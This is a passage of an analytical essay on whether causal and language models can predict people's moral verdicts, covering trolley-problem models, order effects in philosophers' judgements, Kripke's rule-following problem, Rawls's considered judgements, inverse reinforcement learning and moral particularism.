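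A correlation of .97 is impressive, but all 11 cases use the same track layout, and the paper reports no test on held-out cases. For the loop, it checks only the direction of the difference from the switch, and both the model and people find the loop less acceptable. We can also put the three standard cases into the published formula, with F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−7(x − 0.7))) and G(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.3x)). Each case saves five and kills one, so G(4) = 0.77. F is 0.89 if the agent certainly did not intend harm and 0.01 if the agent certainly did.

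The result depends on whether hitting somebody counts as harming them, or only killing does:

| Case | Formula, if hitting counts as harm | Formula, if only killing counts | Approval found by Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 87% | 87% | 81% |
| Loop | 16% | 87% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 16% | 87% | 51% |

We shouldn't take the exact percentages too seriously, because Awad and colleagues asked a different question of different people, and new constants could bring some of the numbers closer. But no constants could make the formula give different answers for the loop and the footbridge. In both cases the agent intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend his death, and the same number of people live. These are the formula's only inputs, yet approval differed by 21 percentage points.

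Adding a variable for personal force, as in the principles behind moral grammar, would probably fix the model. But modellers know to add it because people have already given their verdicts on the footbridge case.

### Learning how much other people count

In the Hank experiment, the researchers chose the model's weights to fit the data. A child has to pick up the weights of the surrounding culture from scattered examples, many of them involving people the child will never meet again. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, compare this to the problem of how children learn a language from limited evidence, which linguists call the poverty of the stimulus. They propose that children don't learn separately how much each person matters. They learn weights on six principles, which concern oneself, kin, one's own group, all people, people with whom one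 exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community:

how much i values j = Σ (i's weight on a principle × 1 if it applies to i and j, or 0 if not) + any special attachment of i to j

In an invented example, Marta gives kin a weight of 0.5 and all people a weight of 0.2, with the rest of her concern going to herself. A cousin then counts for 0.7 and a stranger for 0.2. If each person faces equal harm, she will tend to save her cousin over three strangers, who count for 0.6 together, but not over four, who count for 0.8. We can predict this about someone we have never heard of once we learn that he is her cousin.

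In a society of 20 people, there are 380 facts about how much one person values another. Six weights per person reduce this to 120 numbers. The learner also assumes that people in the same group have similar weights, which helps it estimate the rest. In a simulated society of this size, a learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by relatives and members of its own group. It quickly learned these people's weights but remained quite uncertain about those of the other group. This is efficient learning, since even 500 decisions is only 25 per person on average.

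The simulated people decided by weighing these six principles, with some random noise. The learner already had the right variables and only had to find the weights. Under those conditions a causal model gets new cases right, more or less by design. The simulation can't show whether real people decide this way.

It also leaves out what makes trolley cases difficult. All six principles concern the people's relationship to the agent, so if everyone on the tracks is a stranger, this learner cannot distinguish the switch, loop and footbridge cases, even with perfect weights.

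Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum also model how a judge changes. If a judge becomes attached to a person whom their principles tell them to disregard, they adjust the weights to reduce the conflict. The researchers' example is Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, leads him to care about other Black people too. The model therefore predicts what a judge would say under different conditions, which is the sort of counterfactual the forum critic asked about. But a father who is prejudiced against gay people and learns that his son is gay might resolve the conflict by giving up the prejudice, making an exception for his son or loving him less. The researchers mention these possibilities but model only the change in weights. The same mechanism can also narrow a judge's concern for everyone else if they come to hate one outsider.

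### Effort as a sign of ill will

A vignette usually tells readers what the agent is thinking. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) used animations instead, so that viewers had to infer this from movement. The agent, a blue figure, can see a fireball and is immune to it. A green figure can't see the fireball and gets burned if it touches it. In some animations, the blue figure pushes the green one into the fireball.

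An earlier version of *Moral Dynamics* explains the central idea that people assume others act only if the reward is worth the effort. If an agent goes to a lot of trouble to hurt somebody, people infer that the agent must value the harm highly and so must be bad. The model adds up the force the agent uses to bring about the harm and predicts that people will condemn the agent more the higher the total. It doesn't count effort spent on anything else, such as running in circles beforehand.

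The published paper adds the causal role of the agent's action and reports three experiments. In the last, some participants rated how bad the agent was and others rated how responsible the agent was for the harm. Effort alone predicted the badness ratings, and adding information about causation did not improve the predictions. Effort and causation together predicted the responsibility ratings clearly better than either did alone. This makes sense, because agents who make different amounts of effort can cause the same harm.

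Malle (2021), a review of research on moral judgement, distinguishes four classes of judgement that psychologists often group together. As the animation results illustrate, a model can have the right variables for judging how bad a person is but the wrong ones for judging how responsible that person is. Whether the act was permissible is a separate question from both.

The main rival to Sosa's account is that people react directly to visible features, such as how far the agent moves or whether two figures touch. In the second experiment, with 17 animations, a model using such features correlated with average moral ratings at .97, against .91 for one using effort and causation. But the feature model had more adjustable parameters, and the two performed about equally well on individual ratings left out of the fitting. In the third experiment, the models using effort did better. However, other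 participants had already rated the same animations, so the left-out ratings tested the models on new answers more than on new cases.

Nagel and Waldmann (2012), in *Force dynamics as a basis for moral intuitions*, choose different variables again. They argue that people's moral intuitions come from an intuitive grasp of forces, and they connect this to the norm against interfering with other people's interests.

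Effort is a poor guide to ill will in the footbridge case. Pushing a heavy man takes more effort than flipping a switch, so a model that added up force would correctly predict that people condemn the push more, as most studies find. But the model's reason wouldn't apply here, because the pusher is trying to save five people, and his effort tells us very little about whether he enjoys hurting anyone.

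### Means, force and context

We can also use the variables in these models to examine a model that has no explicit ones. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers for *MoCa*. In 144 of them the question was whether somebody or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62 it was whether an act was morally permissible. They marked which factors each story contained, such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect and whether the agent used personal force. They then collected 25 people's answers to each story and compared them with the answers of language models up to GPT-4.

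Each factor's effect is the average approval of stories with it minus the average approval of stories without it. People generally approved more of harm as a side effect than of harm as a means, but no language model tested showed a clear preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people in giving lower approval to harm involving personal force. The tested models are now old, and current ones may not fail in the same way. The method is still useful because a model that does not distinguish means from side effects will probably misjudge new cases where the difference matters, even if its overall score is good.

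The overall scores weren't good either. Nie and colleagues labelled each story yes, no or ambiguous based on people's answers, and GPT-4 matched the label on 42% of the moral stories. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have matched 47%, because 29 of the 62 stories had that label.

The factor-by-factor comparison of averages isolates the effect of one factor only if the others are balanced. In trolley cases, personal force and harm as a means often occur together, as they do in the footbridge case, so part of the apparent effect of one may be due to the other.

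Another approach is to infer from people's judgements which contexts matter. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of act, such as euthanasia, stealing and lying to comfort somebody. They asked 101 people to blame the act, support it or stay neutral. For each kind of act, their program grouped scenarios with similar proportions of the three answers, and they called each group a moral context. A language model then looked for features that the scenarios in a group shared, such as a patient's explicit consent, and the program learned how strongly each feature indicated each group.

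This procedure matched the majority answer in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the same language models were asked directly for a verdict. The improvement is large, but the models started out no better than random guessing among the three answers, which would be right a third of the time.

These contexts come from people's verdicts. Two euthanasia cases can be put in the same group because similar numbers of people blamed the doctor, even if people objected to the lack of consent in one case and to the patient's age in the other. The features describe what cases in a group tend to have in common, which is not necessarily why people judged them as they did. In the researchers' worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night. The program put this case in the right group, even though the features listed for it include "armed attacker" and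 the scenario doesn't describe the stranger as armed.

Morlat and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs survey data, works best when all the scenarios have a similar sentence structure, and predicts only the majority answer even when people are divided.

### Is a causal model right by design?

The modeller was right that if a model contains the variables that affect Marta's verdict, and combines them as she does, it will correctly predict what she would say if they changed. The critic in the forum never disputed this. But the design guarantees only that the model will have an answer to every counterfactual about its own variables. We can delete the collision from the influence diagram, or give kin more weight, and run the model again, but whether the answer is correct depends on how closely the model resembles Marta.

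The models in this section are surprisingly different, although most of them fit their own data well. For example, they make different predictions about Thomson's handrail variant of the footbridge case. Wobbling a rail takes less effort than shoving a man, so a model that counts only effort would predict less condemnation. The intention model would predict no change, since the plan is the same. Someone who had fitted one of these models to switch cases alone would not have known that the other makes a different prediction here.

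The two theories also explain moral disagreement differently. In Gray's theory, as Varshney presents it, everyone computes wrongness the same way, and people reach different verdicts because they perceive agents, victims and harms differently. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, people can agree about all the facts and still reach different verdicts because they weigh principles differently. If Marta and a friend disagree about the footbridge, Gray's theory predicts that they would agree once they saw the people involved the same way. Under the other theory, they might still disagree. Recording more of their current verdicts may not show which theory is right.

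Fitting the weights to the same vignettes that the model then explains makes this problem worse. The .97 for the Hank experiment shows that intention and lives can account for those 11 cases, and perhaps that nothing else is needed for them, but it doesn't rule out other factors mattering in other cases. Even a test on held-out cases, like the one by Agrawal and colleagues, would not rule this out if the new cases used the same factors as the old ones.

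When a causal model fails, it is much easier to see what is missing than when a language model fails. The intention model, for example, gives the loop and the footbridge the same answer, and we can see exactly why, so we know what kind of variable to look for. This makes structured models good tools for research, and a series of them, each correcting the last one's failure, might come quite close to how people judge. But we can only find a failure by comparing a model's answer with people's verdicts, and we have no verdicts for on-the-spot responses to the footbridge.

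None of the models described here includes a concern for sharing pain fairly over time, though this concern led many participants in the experiment with real electric shocks to change their decision when they chose again. An influence diagram of the second round would contain the same three people, button and shocks as the first. The intention model would therefore give the same verdict in both rounds, however carefully its weights had been fitted, unless someone had added a node for who had already been hurt.

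## Is there a fact about what people would judge, and which answers are mistakes?

A causal model of Marta can predict what she would say about a new case only if there is a fact about what she would say. Some of her answers might also be mistakes, even by her own standards, and a model that predicted her perfectly would reproduce those mistakes. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised both problems about addition, a much simpler subject, in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*.

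Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quaddition:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic argues that you should answer 5 if you want to go on using "plus" as you did before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke thought this suggestion was wild, but he wanted to know which fact about you makes it false. With rules A and B, the question was which rule the evidence of a million verdicts supports. Kripke's sceptic grants you perfect knowledge of your own past and asks whether anything in it settles what you meant.

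Kripke rejected the natural answer that you meant addition because you were disposed to give the sum. You would have answered 125 if anyone had asked, but he objected that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. A function that matches addition for every number you could handle, and gives 5 for the rest, fits all your dispositions as well as addition does.

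He also objected that people have dispositions to make mistakes. In an example from the encyclopedia, Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she got the sum wrong, but if her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", she has correctly calculated some other function.

Kripke was writing about meaning, so applying his objections to moral verdicts is a further step. A model of Marta describes her dispositions to give verdicts. The finitude objection then becomes a doubt about whether there are any facts about verdicts she will never give, and the error objection becomes the question of which of her verdicts are mistakes. The error objection matters a great deal to someone who wants her reflective verdict, but not to someone who only wants to predict her vignette verdicts, since a model used for that should predict her mistakes too.

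### Are verdicts that nobody gives real?

In the 2015 forum argument, the modeller wanted to describe the thoughts and feelings that people "will or would have in certain scenarios". A commenter replied that no such thing exists and, when asked how these thoughts and feelings fail to be part of the world, answered only, "By not existing." Both sides have better arguments than those made in the thread.

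The modeller can point out that a glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard, an example the philosopher Simon Blackburn used against Kripke. The glass would break if struck in any of infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, which no glass will ever reach intact. If a glass can have a disposition that covers situations it will never be in, perhaps a person can too. We also routinely rely on facts about how people would react, as when somebody keeps a secret because a friend would be furious to hear it.

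Paul Boghossian, another philosopher, replied that the two cases differ. The glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass. A person who could add the longest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe, and we can't learn anything about the person we started with from how such a creature would answer. With a brain like that, that person would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude that she has the potential to be world champion.

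On this test, Marta on the footbridge resembles the glass. She could stand on a bridge tomorrow with the brain she has now, and only ethics prevents anyone from arranging the rest. So the finitude objection gives us little reason to doubt that she has an on-the-spot response. It gives us more reason to doubt that she has a reflective verdict. Nobody could take in every fact that bears on killing one person to save five, and if Marta could, she might not be much like the person she is now. Kripke, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, made a similar point about adding. If someone stuffed his head with extra brain matter, he might go insane or start to follow a rule like quaddition. Theories that define what is good for people by what they would want with full information face the same difficulty.

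The commenter who denied these facts could instead argue that a glass is fragile because of a structure it already has, whereas Marta may have no view of the footbridge until somebody asks her. The commenter could add that "if Marta were on the bridge" describes many possible situations. She might be tired or rested, alone or watched, or have been reading about the switch case that morning. If her response differs among these situations, the question of what she would do has no answer unless the situation is specified.

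This argument supports less than the commenter claimed. There could still be a fact about what Marta would judge at nine in the morning, rested and alone, having just read the switch case. But there might be no single verdict that she would give regardless of such details. Whether that is a serious problem depends on how much verdicts vary with details that seem irrelevant.

### How much verdicts depend on how we ask

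One such detail is the order of the questions, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. This was a problem for the expertise defence, the argument that unreliable intuitions in untrained people are no evidence of unreliable intuitions in trained ones (*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous).

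Schwitzgebel and Cushman then ran a larger experiment that gave expertise a better chance to make a difference, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case. Half also rated pushing a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar, and the rest rated pulling a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor into its path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

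| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People who read the switch case first thought flipping the switch was slightly good, while people who had just read one of the other cases thought it was very slightly bad. As a result, only 24% gave the switch and the push the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 45% when the push came first.

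Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated their two cases alike when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. These figures combine the push and trapdoor versions. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems were no less affected by the order than those who did not. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long to answer, but the order influenced them just as much.

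An order effect isn't always irrational, because a reader may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. After thinking about the push, someone might notice for the first time that the man at the switch also kills a person who was in no danger. But this is a poor explanation of the effect among ethics professors, because most of them had presumably known both cases for years.

The effect might even have shaped the philosophical literature. In a comment on a blog post by Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Mike Otsuka repeated his suggestion, published in 2008, that philosophers may accept diverting the trolley in looping cases because Thomson introduced the loop alongside the ordinary switch. When Otsuka showed undergraduates the footbridge case and then a looping case, before they had seen the switch, most of those who raised a hand called both impermissible. Schwitzgebel replied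 that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they reach.

The order of cases may influence the principles people endorse as well as their verdicts, but the evidence is mixed. In the post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that he and Cushman asked philosophers whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of those who had seen the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push case first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to encourage the same tendency, the figures were 70% and 28%. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the effect, as 59% endorsed the doctrine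 with the switch first and 62% with it second.

Other changes in how a question is asked can reverse a verdict. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who rated each act separately thought the direct killing was worse, but people who saw the two side by side thought it was better. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment, as they do consumer preferences.

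People do not construct their verdicts from nothing, however. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, put the same six dilemmas to 288 people twice, about a week apart. On the footbridge, 48% changed their rating, but only 10% moved to the other side of the scale. On a dilemma labelled "gas", 20% changed sides. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so the study held constant one of the things most likely to change their answers. Still, the footbridge was the case that order affected least in the 2015 experiment. The evidence that people lack a settled verdict is stronger for the switch, which most people find easy, than for the footbridge.

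### Reporting a spread of answers, or none

If Marta approves of flipping the switch when she reads that case first but disapproves when she has just read the footbridge case, a model that always outputs "permissible" is right about her only when the switch case comes first. It would be better for the model to report both answers and what each depends on. A good causal model of Marta should be able to do this, since the order of the cases affects her answer.

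A model could also report a spread, such as "permissible, 50%", but that percentage would be ambiguous. When half of Awad and colleagues' respondents chose to push, they might all have held firm opinions and disagreed with one another, or each might have been close to undecided. Asking the same people again, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did, helps to distinguish these possibilities. A model would be much more useful if it reported how often people disagree with one another separately from how often they change their own answers.

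Two vignettes can be presented in only two orders, so we can give a spread of responses by weighting the orders equally. A spread is harder to give for the on-the-spot response, because Marta could end up on a bridge above a runaway trolley in countless circumstances. We have no basis for deciding how much weight to give any one of them, such as a rainy evening after an argument with her sister.

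The model might instead give no answer when a verdict varies with such details. This is reasonable if a user wants a person's settled opinion and she has none. But a model can also fail to predict a firm opinion because it has too little data about her, and a user who sees only a blank can't tell whether more data would help. A model that gave no answer whenever a verdict varied at all would also give none on most trolley cases, including ones where people rarely change sides.

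Anyone who still wants a single verdict has to choose the conditions under which Marta's answer counts. An obvious choice is conditions in which nothing interferes with her judgement. That requires a way to tell interference from judgement, which is the subject of Kripke's error objection.

### Competence and performance

Linguists face a similar problem with sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died." Most people reject this sentence on first hearing, because the limits of memory make them lose track of it. Yet it is built the same way as "The mouse the cat bit died", with one more clause inside, and many linguists count it as grammatical. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker says and accepts. Performance reflects competence, but also tiredness, distraction and lapses of memory.

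The distinction lets us say that Smith knows how to add but a faulty habit gets in the way. Defenders of a moral grammar can likewise treat some verdicts as slips by people who know better. But to call something a slip, we need an independent idea of what the person knows, and Kripke's sceptic asked us to supply exactly that for Smith.

Jared Warren proposes that a person means addition if she reliably gives the sum in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover. This deals with occasional errors, but Smith may be sober and well rested and still forget to carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that somebody might reliably give the sum in normal situations while meaning another function and miscalculating it. We could exclude this by counting a situation as normal only if she means addition in it, but then we would have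 assumed what we set out to explain.

Suppose Marta is sober, rested and unhurried, and still refuses to push. Her refusal could express her moral competence or be a systematic error like Smith's. A hearer given time and a pencil will usually see that the sentence about the mouse makes sense. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for the footbridge. In the 2015 experiment, 54% of the people who answered normally rated their two cases alike, but only 39% of those told to reflect did. Whether reflection removed mistakes or added them depends on whether the cases differ morally.

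Mistakes seem easier to identify when answers contradict each other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants to choose between a safe programme, which would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster, and a risky one, which might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options stated how many would die, and 32% did when they stated how many would be saved. The numbers were equivalent, so someone whose answer would change with the wording seems to be making a mistake.

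The pair of answers may not contain a mistake at all. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which could make it reasonable to prefer the safe programme under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains the answers of experts who knew such problems well. But if they are right and the pair contains a mistake, we still don't know which answer it is, because the inconsistency is equally good evidence against both.

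### Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls tried to say which moral verdicts deserve our trust, and he began by describing the people who give them. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, is willing to reconsider an opinion and tries to allow for their own prejudices. Such a judge can also imagine other people's interests and weigh each as carefully as if it were their own. Rawls refused to define competent judges by their verdicts or principles, because he wanted to use their verdicts as evidence for principles and such a definition would have made the argument circular.

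He then set seven conditions for a judgement to count as considered. A reader's verdict on the footbridge vignette falls short on several of them.

| Rawls's condition | A reader's verdict on the footbridge |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Meets it |
| The judge does not stand to gain from the verdict | Meets it |
| The conflict is real, and preferably ordinary and not too difficult | Fails |
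| The judge has looked into the facts and everyone concerned has had a fair hearing | Fails, since there is nobody to hear |
| The judge feels certain | Some readers do |
| Competent judges agree, at different times and places | Fails, if philosophers are competent |
| The judge has not reached the verdict by consciously applying moral principles | Some readers have not |

A model trained only on considered judgements in this sense would have no verdicts on the footbridge or any other imaginary case to learn from. Rawls would not have seen this as a loss, because he wanted to start from familiar problems that people have had a chance to think about.

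The conditions are sensible, but choosing them requires some moral opinion. Rawls excluded judges with something to gain on the grounds that fear and partiality are recognised obstacles to justice. Somebody who thinks that parents owe more to their own children might reply that a completely detached judge would miss something important about families. Rawls defended his choice by saying that he had picked characteristics that help people come to know things, not the privileges of any race or class. This defence works well for intelligence and knowledge of the facts, but less well for giving everyone's interests the same care. He included that condition because fair decisions require it, which we can only know if we already know something about fairness. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, makes a related complaint that the outcome was more doctrinaire than a method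 presented as objective should have allowed.

Some conditions are still needed, if only to exclude the verdicts of drunk people. But two careful engineers could choose different conditions. One might discard verdicts given in distress, because distress impairs judgement. The other might discard verdicts from people who felt nothing as they imagined the push, because those people had not grasped what it would be like. If distressed readers are more likely to condemn the push, the two models will learn different moral judgements from the same survey, and the survey can't show which engineer was right.

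### A rule against using people, or squeamishness?

No amount of data would remove the need for such choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even if we watched Marta in every possible situation and favoured simple explanations, we could not work out what she values and where she goes wrong.

They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer observes what people do and infers what they want. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person values it, and a planner, which turns these values into behaviour:

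planner(values) = behaviour

The planner contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and weaknesses. The computer has to find the values, and Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by giving it perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour in every situation.

Suppose that Marta would flip the switch but refuses to push the man, and would refuse in any other case where saving people meant using somebody. If we treat her verdicts as part of her behaviour, she also calls pushing wrong. Two explanations fit:

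| | What she values | How she chooses | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has a rule | Lives, minus a large penalty for using anybody | Takes the option with the highest score | Flips it | Refuses |
| She is squeamish | Lives only | Takes the option with the highest score, but recoils from any that uses somebody | Flips it | Refuses |

With a penalty of 100, the first Marta scores pushing at 5 − 1 − 100 = −96 and standing still at 0, so she stands still. The second scores pushing at 4, and would think it best if she could bring herself to do it. No observation will tell them apart, because they behave identically in every case.

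With more cases, we could learn more precisely when Marta refuses, but not whether to write that condition into her values or her planner. If squeamishness is about touching people, for example, a squeamish Marta would be willing to pull a lever, which we could check. In the 2015 experiment, the average rating was 5.3 for the push, 4.5 for the trapdoor and 3.7 for the switch, which suggests that physical contact accounts for a good part of the difference. But we could describe the effect of contact either as a bias or as a rule against laying hands on people.

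Simplicity doesn't help us choose between the two explanations of Marta, because each has to include the condition "if it uses somebody, don't" once. This is a little surprising, because simplicity looks like a good answer to Kripke's sceptic. David Lewis argued that adding is more natural to intend than quadding, which he called "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones, but neither explanation of Marta has that defect.

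For their general result, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits Marta's behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that lists what she does. But some absurd explanations need only a few more lines of code than that. One is that Marta values nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does. A third is that she has the opposite values and always does what serves them worst.

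A sensible explanation has to be longer, because it must specify her biases and how strong they are. A computer that favoured simpler explanations would therefore tend to choose an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they argue for this last step but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing both the values and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. The whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a peculiar enough language any explanation can be short.

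The computer in their argument can still predict everything Marta will do. The result concerns what she values, so it matters for her reflective verdict. If she has a rule, she would presumably keep it after thinking carefully, but if she is squeamish, she would wish she were braver. The difference also matters to anyone trying to help her, because offering to push the man for her would be kind if she is squeamish but would appal her if she has a rule.

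### Assumptions, regrets and processes

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. They must therefore share beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and people could not have learned them from observation alone.

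Modest assumptions would rule out the absurd explanations. If we assume that people are usually competent at simple tasks, we can conclude that a hungry person who walks to the fridge wants food, rather than that they hate food and are terrible at avoiding it. But this assumption doesn't rule out either explanation of Marta, because she is competent at simple tasks under both. A stronger assumption, common in this field, is that people mostly choose what they value and otherwise err at random. Marta refuses every time, so a computer programmed with this assumption would infer that she has a rule. If a man never boards a plane because he is afraid of flying, it would likewise infer that he has a rule against it and doesn't want to see his family abroad.

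We need an assumption about whether recoiling from using somebody is a bias, and people may not share one. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people disagree even about simple gambles. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory, they disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

We could also ask Marta. If the man who never flies says he longs to visit his family, hates his fear and has paid for a course to overcome it, we have excellent reason to think that the fear is not one of his values. Likewise, if Marta said "I should have pushed him, but I froze", we would take her to be squeamish. In the formal argument her words are more behaviour, and a perverse enough planner could produce them whatever she valued. But we can set such planners aside with the modest assumption that people usually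 have some idea of what they want. I think this reply is more useful in ordinary life than the others.

It helps less with the footbridge. Marta has never faced that choice, so she can only predict her regret. Real regret would also be hard to interpret, because a person with a rule against using people could follow it and still be haunted by five deaths. People's reports about their own values also vary with trivial things such as the order of survey questions, according to research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, much as the order of cases changed verdicts on the switch. If we asked Marta about the five and she wished she had pushed, but we asked about the man and she was glad she had not, we would have to decide which report to believe.

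The remaining possibility is to look at how she reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, bets very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. The two explanations give her opposite goals but predict the same move.

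If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to find out which of two versions she was. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. This would work only if the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" really stood for those things. A human brain has no labels, so we would first have to work out what each part of it represents.

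Even so, evidence about how Marta decides might show that she never works out how many people would live, or that she reacts to the thought of touching the man rather than using him. Either finding would rule out some explanations that fit her behaviour. But suppose we found that she counts the lives correctly and pictures the push, and then horror stops her. The horror could be an obstacle to acting on her values, or it could be part of holding one of them. Most people would feel the same horror at the thought of torturing a child, and we wouldn't call that squeamishness.

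## Do moral verdicts follow a pattern that a model could extend to new cases?

Every model described so far computes a verdict from a description of an act. For this to work on new cases, the acts that people call wrong must have something in common that the model can find in the descriptions. The philosopher John McDowell argued that they may not, because however many acts we list that people describe with a moral word, there may be no way to group just those acts in non-moral terms. A cruel lie, for example, may look much more like a kind lie than like a cruel beating.

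Philosophers who say that morality is shapeless mean that acts with the same moral verdict need not share any pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends this claim with an example about filial piety. An elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents, and a Chinese observer sees this as an act of piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not see what is pious about them. Knowing about the costumes and dancing would not help the foreigner decide whether it is also pious for a son to hide his illness from his mother.

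A model given only descriptions and verdicts seems to be in the same position as the foreigner. It could store every recorded verdict and still have no basis for judging a new case.

McDowell's claim is consistent with the view, accepted by nearly everyone in this debate, that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If that view is right, an endless list pairing every possible act, described in non-moral terms, with its correct verdict would contain no contradictions. But both sides agree that such a list is not a moral principle, because it explains nothing and is full of irrelevant detail. It wouldn't help a learner either, because no part that we could write down would determine the remaining verdicts.

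### Features that change sides

McDowell's claim is close to moral particularism, the view that moral thinking does not depend on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles as at best crutches, which a morally sensitive person would not need. The best-known argument for the view is that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. There is usually reason to make a remark if it is funny, particularly when everyone is too gloomy. But if the remark mocks a nervous speaker, being funny makes it worse, because more people will laugh. Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent particularist, thinks that the effect of any feature could reverse in this way.

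This variation alone should not worry anyone building a model. Agrawal and colleagues found that people hold illegal crossing against adults more than against children, and could add that difference to their equations. Kant's theory also lets a feature's moral weight vary. On one reading, making somebody happy counts in an act's favour only if the happiness is compatible with the moral law. A rule can include exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions, as long as they follow a pattern. A model would have trouble with new cases only if the exceptions followed no pattern, which is what the shapelessness claim implies.

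### How does anyone learn the word "wrong"?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe a person who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges the act right. After learning that many more people died as a result, the person returns to the first verdict. Non-moral information evidently guides these changes of mind.

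Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, as Tsu presents it, is about how people learn moral words. Children hear "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts, and then apply it to new ones in much the same way as everybody else. The best explanation, according to Jackson and his co-authors, is that the acts share something that the children have learned to recognise. This shared feature may be enormously complex, and nobody need be able to describe it.

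An obvious objection is that games seem to have nothing in common, as Wittgenstein pointed out, and yet people learn the word "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that the common feature can be a list of alternatives. Chess and tennis both have a winner, and tennis and catch both use a ball, so all three have a winner or use a ball. This sounds like cheating, since all three also share the feature of being chess, tennis or catch. But there is a difference that matters to a learner. "Chess, tennis or catch" gives no help with golf, whereas "has a winner or uses a ball" counts golf as a game. (It also counts an election, so the list needs work.)

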